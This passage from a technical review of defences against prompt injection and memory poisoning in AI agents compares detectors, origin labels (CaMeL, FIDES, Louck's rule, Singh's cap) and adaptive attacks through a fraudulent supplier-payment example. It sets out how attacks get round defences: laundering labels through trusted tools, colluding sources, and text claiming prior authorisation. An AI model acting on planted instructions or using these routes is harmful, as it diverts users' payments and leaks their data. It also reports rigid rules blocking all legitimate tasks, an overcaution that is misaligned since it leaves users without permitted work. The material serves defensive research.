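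Researchers already use early execution to speed up agents. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) starts some tool calls before all the information for them has arrived, but holds back those that would make irreversible changes. *AOSpec* (2026) relies on isolated environments that can undo changes to files and running programs, and it excludes any effect it can't isolate. A developer who ran a judge in parallel with the agent would need the same restrictions. The agent could edit a local file before the judge finished, but it couldn't pay a supplier or send an email. Even opening a web page can be irreversible, because the request may carry private data to the site's owner.

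For very fast tools, this saves little time unless the agent is also allowed to start planning its next step before the verdict arrives. If the judge then rejects the action, the software has to discard that planning, the action's result and any notes the agent saved, or the rejected content could continue to influence the agent. The developer still pays for the discarded work.

### When an attacker runs up the bill

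Most of these savings depend on ordinary traffic. An attacker can instead send long documents, which give the judge more to read, or text that looks doubtful to the classifier, which goes to the expensive judge. In the example with 10 consequential actions, sending all of them to the judge would raise the delay from 2.4 seconds to about 20. The attacker can cause this without getting anything past the judge. Repeated alarms can also take up people's time. For example, Anthropic's auto mode returns to manual approvals after repeated blocks.

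Developers can limit the cost by capping how much text the judge reads and how often it runs. CAITLYN reads only the beginning and end of texts over one mebibyte. Its second component, which writes new detection rules after an attack gets through, can run at most 10 times a day, with a budget of 40,000 tokens each time. Without these limits, a flood of new attacks could become very expensive. In one experiment, the component used about 2.18 million tokens and produced four rules that the researchers kept.

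The developer must also decide what happens when the agent reaches a limit. By default, CAITLYN lets text through when an inspection fails or takes too long. This keeps the agent working, but an overloaded judge then offers no protection. Holding the text until the judge responds would be safer, but would let an attacker halt the agent. The choice can depend on the action. An agent that summarises news could reasonably continue without a verdict, whereas a payment to a new bank account can usually wait.

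## Deciding by a message's origin instead of its wording

A genuine supplier notice and a fraudulent one can have identical wording, but software can still decide what to do with the account number in a notice by checking how it arrived. A number from the company's own register can go straight into a payment, while one from a web page needs confirmation. The software labels each item with the channel that delivered it, keeps the label when the agent summarises the item or passes it to a tool, and checks the label before any consequential action, so no model has to rate the text.

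### Labels that follow the data

Deciding by a message's origin is a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Narisetty and colleagues trace its use in agents to a 1977 model by K. J. Biba, which has two rules. A program that reads low-trust data drops to that level of trust, and a program at a low level cannot change anything at a higher one. Under these rules, an agent that had read a stranger's web page could no longer authorise a payment. Software outside the model enforces the rules, so text that persuades the model doesn't change them.

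One trust level for the whole agent is crude. After reading a single web page, the accounts agent couldn't pay anyone, even suppliers whose details came from the register. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, labels individual values instead. One model plans the tool calls from the user's request, without seeing any outside content. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside content and returns values such as an account number. Ordinary software carries out the plan, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks that record against a policy before each tool call.

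For an invoice, the plan might be to find the supplier's account number and pay the amount due. The fraudulent page couldn't add another payment, because the planning model never reads the page. The page could supply a false account number, but that number would be labelled as coming from the page, and the company's policy could require account numbers to come from the register.

*FIDES*, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues also published in 2025, labels messages and tool results by trust and by confidentiality. It can require that the agent decide to make a tool call based only on trusted input. The confidentiality labels guard against leaks, such as the agent sending a customer list to an outside address.

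Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which *CaMeL* completed 77% of *AgentDojo* tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. *CaMeL* used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Its labels can also miss influence that doesn't involve copying a value. If a page affects only whether the agent makes a payment, for example, the payment may not carry the page's label. *CaMeL*'s developers demonstrated two leaks through similar indirect influence.

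### Louck's rule for stored memories

*CaMeL* and *FIDES* protect a single session, but the supplier's account number waits in memory for weeks. Louck extends origin labels to that case with a design that has four parts:

- **Authority set at writing.** When the agent stores an item, its origin fixes what it may do. Items from the user or a trusted tool can support consequential actions, the agent's own notes can only inform answers, and outside items have no authority to act.
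- **Inherited labels.** Anything the agent derives from an untrusted item is also untrusted, however harmless the new wording looks. The same applies to a tool's output if the agent gave the tool untrusted input.
- **Release.** An untrusted value can become usable if two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user approves the exact action.
- **A log.** The software records each decision in a form that reveals later tampering.

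Before a consequential action, the software takes the value that matters most, such as the account number, and runs a short check:

1. If no untrusted item in the retrieved memories supports the value, it allows the action.
2. If at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, it allows the action.
3. If the user has just approved this exact action, it uses up the approval and allows the action.
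4. Otherwise, it holds the action until the user confirms it.

In the supplier example, the web page gets an untrusted label and the agent's note inherits it. Weeks later, the agent proposes to pay the new account. The register still holds the old number, so no trusted source confirms the new one, and the software asks the user. If the supplier has changed banks, staff can verify this and update the register. Once the bank's confirmation service also matches the account to the supplier, the payment can go ahead without asking the user.

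At first, the rule treats the honest and fraudulent notices identically, as a detector would. Unlike a detector, it leaves the question open until someone with better evidence can answer it. The rule doesn't establish who owns the account, so if the user approves the payment without checking, the thief still gets the money.

The rule can also fail when a company tool stores outside information. For example, the agent might copy the false number into the supplier directory's remarks. A later search might send the directory only the supplier's name, which is trusted input. Unless the directory keeps the label on the remark, the false number comes back as trusted, and step 1 allows the payment if the agent hasn't also retrieved its old note. A company could prevent this by storing labels in the directory, or by not trusting fields that the agent can edit.

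### Attack success and the cost of removing each part

In Louck's main benchmark, no attack succeeded, either directly or through any of the three laundering channels. With 192 runs per channel, the results are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% on similar attacks. The rule also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed.

The test software gives each item its correct origin and the attacker cannot change it, so the zero shows only that the rule works when the labels are right. The test did not measure how often a company would get them right. A test with Mem0, a memory product that uses a language model to rewrite what it stores, is more informative. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without the defence and in none with it. The labels survived the rewriting because the software kept them in a separate record. The defended agent also completed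 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same as the undefended one.

Louck then removed one part at a time, using the blatant attacks, disguised attacks and forged approvals from the earlier judge tests:

| Version | Attack success, by style | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44 / 28 / 22% | 96% |
| Full design | 0 / 0 / 0% | 96% |
| Without origin labels | 44 / 28 / 22% | 96% |
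| Without the release rule | 0 / 0 / 0% | 77% |
| Without the log | 0 / 0 / 0% | 96% |

The labels provide all the protection. The release rule lets the agent complete legitimate tasks that depend on outside information, and without it, utility falls from 96% to 77%. The drop depends on how many such tasks the benchmark contains, so an agent that works mostly with suppliers' emails could lose far more utility.

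The release rule is only as strong as the sources behind it. Louck tested this on three models by letting the attacker control sources that the software trusted:

| Sources the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| One | Two | 0% |
| Two independent sources | Two | 67% |
| Two from one organisation, counted separately | Two | 67% |
| Two from one organisation, counted as one | Two | 0% |
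| Two independent sources | Three | 0% |

Once two independent sources confirm the false value, the rule allows the payment, and the attacks that still fail probably do so because the agent didn't attempt it. Requiring three confirmations restores the protection, but the user must then approve any legitimate action with only two sources.

Independence is hard to establish. Louck requires sources to have separate identities and administrators and no shared source of data. The software checks whether they belong to the same organisation or system. But a clerk might have updated the company register from the fraudulent notice, and an accounting system might have copied the register. The two records could look independent even though both repeat the attacker's claim.

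A single compromised source can also be more dangerous than the table shows. In that test, the trusted source confirmed a value that had come from outside. If the attacker controls a trusted tool that supplies the false number itself, there may be no untrusted item to trigger the check, and step 1 allows the payment. A company could require a second confirmation for every new payee, whatever the label, but it would then have to check more legitimate payments.

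### Capping a content score by origin

Some developers may want to keep a content score because it helps the agent choose between conflicting memories. They can do so under Singh's cap:

trust score = min(origin, content)

If a web page has an origin score of 0.2, its overall score is 0.2, even if its confident wording earns a content score of 0.9. A low content score also caps the result, so a hedged statement from a trusted colleague might score 0.9 for origin but only 0.3 overall.

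Singh simulated an attacker trying to overturn a fact that four trusted statements had established. A memory that kept the latest statement and one that favoured confident wording both adopted the false value every time. A majority vote worked against three false statements but failed against ten. With the origin score at 0.2, the capped memory resisted even 50 false statements. When Singh removed the origin term, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

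The protection depends on keeping the cap low enough. When there are two possible values, each statement with trust score r multiplies the odds in favour of its value by

r / (1 − r)

Each statement multiplies the odds in favour of its claim by s/(1 − s), where s is its trust score. At a score of 0.5, this factor is 1, so repetition has no effect. At 0.6, it is 1.5. If the four trusted statements each score 0.9, they create odds of 6,561 to 1 (9⁴), which 22 false statements at 0.6 are enough to overturn. This fits Singh's finding that the defence held up to a score of 0.5, however many false statements were repeated, but failed above about 0.55.

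A statement with a trust score below 0.5 counts as evidence against the value it states, which causes errors when an untrusted source is right. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a cap of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. The cap also failed completely when a trusted tool repeated the attacker's claim, because the claim then carried the tool's high score. Giving the claim its original low score stopped the attack, but Singh only simulated the tracking of the claim's origin that this requires.

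*Forget to Improve* subtracts a penalty for doubtful origin instead. Its score for each memory is

(value − λ × harm) / size

Here λ sets how heavily harm counts, including doubtful origin. Removing the origin-related term raised the attack success rate to 75% but hardly changed task accuracy. When attackers could forge an entry's origin, they succeeded up to 30% of the time.

These results don't isolate the effect of origin, because the same term also penalises text that resembles an instruction. That helps the system accept useful outside information, but it could also lead the system to accept the supplier's notice, which contains no instruction. A subtracted penalty is also weaker than a cap, because a memory that looks valuable enough can outweigh it.

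### When the labels are wrong

All of these designs depend on the software assigning the right label at the start. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they reviewed fully specifies how to do this. Most of those systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, but Willison points out that an attacker can trick a user into pasting outside text. If an employee pastes the fraudulent notice into a payment request, such a system treats the false account number as trusted.

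Programming mistakes can have the same effect. *FIDES* treats unlabelled items as trusted. Treating them as untrusted would be safer, but a forgotten label would then interrupt legitimate work.

The software also has to know which items a value came from. Louck's main benchmark supplies this information, but the test with three attack styles relied on matching text. An attacker could evade this matching by disguising the value. An agent might also assemble an account number from fragments on several pages. Louck suggests attaching labels to the values, as *CaMeL* does, but leaves this to future work.

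Supporters can reply that labels are easier to secure than judgements about wording. Developers can authenticate a connection to the company register, test it, and correct a faulty label for every item that uses the channel, whereas a detector must handle each new wording an attacker invents. However, an attacker who finds a mislabelled channel may be able to use it repeatedly until somebody notices.

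### Useful information from outside

Some tasks require an agent to rely on content the user has never seen. For example, a user might ask an agent to book a table on a website using login details saved in a file. A defence that treats only the wording of the request as trusted would block the login, because the request contains neither the login details nor the website's instructions.

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, tested *CaMeL* on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, daily life and software development. Outside content in these tasks often includes instructions that the agent needs to follow. Agents using *CaMeL* completed none of the attack-free tasks on any of the five models tested.

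That result raises serious concern about rigid rules, but it may overstate how much *CaMeL* reduces task completion in other settings. On *AgentDojo*, *CaMeL*'s developers reported 77% of tasks completed under attack with o3, while Zhang and Lu measured 33% with GPT-4o. The different model, or policies less suited to the tasks, could explain much of the gap.

ATrust at first treats only the user's request as trusted. A small trained model divides each tool output into segments and labels each one as relevant or irrelevant to the task. The system adds the relevant segments to the trusted material and uses them to assess later outputs. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, this reduced attack success from 50.2% to 3.6% and raised task completion under attack from 37.0% to 46.2%. When the system could compare new content only with the original request, attack success was 14.0%, so the segments accepted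 earlier seem to help it detect later attacks.

This makes ATrust more flexible than fixed origin rules, but it bases trust on content. The supplier's notice is highly relevant to paying that supplier, so ATrust would probably accept it and might then use it to judge later information. Zhang and Lu also tried two adaptive attacks. Automated rewriting raised the attack success rate from 3.6% to 8.3%, and adding a sentence that called the sources trusted and useful raised it to 12.1%. That sentence would have no effect on a label based only on the channel.

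Louck's rule avoids some of this blocking in another way. It lets the agent use outside information once the user approves the action, but the user then has to review these actions.

### Asking the user without relying on habit

Anthropic's tests with paid participants suggested that people who see many approval requests may stop reading them. An origin rule can reduce these requests by requiring approval only when a consequential action depends on an unconfirmed outside value. If staff verify a supplier's new account once and save it in a trusted register, later payments to it need no approval.

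The wording of the request also matters, because a user who sees only "Pay supplier?" has little reason to object. The user has something to check if the request adds that the account number came from a web page and differs from the one in the register.

The software also has to apply the approval to the right action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) examines an agent that needs permission to send messages. If the user approves the sending tool without specifying the message, an injected call can use the permission first to send private data, and the software then blocks the reply the user meant to approve. Approving the exact message prevents the attacker from sending anything else, although someone who can observe the timing may still learn a little.

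Louck also ties each approval to the details of one action, including the payee and amount, and lets the agent use the approval only once. An attacker therefore can't change the account number after the user agrees, but this doesn't help if the user agrees to the wrong number.

### What proofs and adaptive tests can establish

Dongol's wider study uses Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to compare defences in 25 small example agents. The proofs assume a worst case in which the attacker chooses which outside text the model obeys and when. A defence passes if injections reveal to the attacker only what the agent's normal task could also have revealed. For example, if an agent already shares the user's calendar with anyone who requests a meeting, its defence can pass even if an injection makes the agent share that calendar.

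The main positive result is a proof about a rule that permanently removes every tool an injection could use, either before or when the agent first reads untrusted content. The proof covers injections that each make a single call, and it assumes the model obeys them on a schedule fixed in advance. Removing the tools later leaves a gap in which an injected call can send out private data. The rule can also prevent useful work, because an agent that loses its email tool when it reads a message can't reply.

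Origin labels have a similar drawback. In Dongol's simplified version of *CaMeL*, checking labels prevents leaks but also blocks the legitimate reply. In another example, the agent's plan sends a 1 or a 0 depending on an answer drawn from outside text, and the attacker can make that answer vary with the user's private notes. Neither digit carries a private label, but the choice between them reveals something about the notes. *CaMeL* has a stricter mode designed to track this kind of influence, but Dongol didn't model it.

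The study covers only leaks, so its findings don't directly apply to a payment to a false account. A detector that filtered out every instruction the model might obey would make the agent secure in the study's sense, but the developer would have to show that the detector removes them all. Marking outside text and telling the model to ignore it offers no guarantee under the worst-case assumption.

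A proof also depends on its assumptions, so defences still need to be tested by attacking working systems. Narisetty and colleagues attacked *Progent*, which enforces a policy on tool calls. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The attacker knew that *Progent* lets a language model revise its policy, so the planted text presented the harmful action as a necessary step that somebody had already authorised.

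| Condition | Average attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, fixed attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| *Progent*, fixed attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| *Progent*, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack's gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the result may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The office-work tasks provide no evidence about security, because no attack on them succeeded even without *Progent*. *Progent* needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, partly because it kept revising its policy.

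This was one handwritten attack, a much easier test than the searches that Nasr and colleagues ran against detectors. *Progent* also doesn't track where values came from, so the test gives little information about *CaMeL*, *FIDES* or Louck's rule. Louck did use forged approvals to test an attacker who knows the design is origin-based, but these change only the text, which the rule ignores. A harder test would try to obtain a false label, trick the user into approving an action, or cause harm using only actions that the rules allow.

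Origin rules are still likely to resist rewording better than detectors do. Rewording can change a detector's verdict directly, whereas an attacker facing an origin rule has to find a mistake in the labels, the policy or the approval process. It is not known how often real systems contain such mistakes.

### Where a detector still helps

Origin rules for actions do little to prevent false or biased answers. If the user asks for a summary of the supplier's page, the agent may repeat the false account number, and the user may pay it through a banking website. Louck found that planted memories often influenced answers under every defence tested, including the origin rule. Showing the source would help the user, and a detector could add a warning if the page contained hidden instructions or a suspicious claim.

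A detector could also flag harmful actions that the rules allow. For example, an agent that is allowed to email colleagues, and that uses only trusted data, might still send a confidential file unrelated to the request. A judge that compares the action with the request could catch this. It might also detect unusual behaviour after a trusted source has been compromised, although it would miss a false value that looked ordinary.

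Removing obvious attacks early could also spare users some approval requests. If a classifier blocked a page with an open instruction to send money, the agent wouldn't propose that payment, so the user wouldn't have to review it. The classifier would have to prevent enough of these requests to justify the useful pages it would block by mistake.

These uses are safe only if a detector's approval never raises an item's authority. The detector may add a warning, lower a score or hold an action, but an item that passes should keep its original label. Otherwise, an attacker could evade the origin rule by getting an item past the detector. With this restriction, a missed attack does not weaken the origin rule, and a false alarm leads only to the loss of time or useful information.

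In the supplier example, the origin rule would stop the payment and a judge could help write the approval request. The judge could point out that the new account number came from a web page and that unexpected changes of bank details are a common form of fraud, and advise the user to call the supplier on the number already on file.
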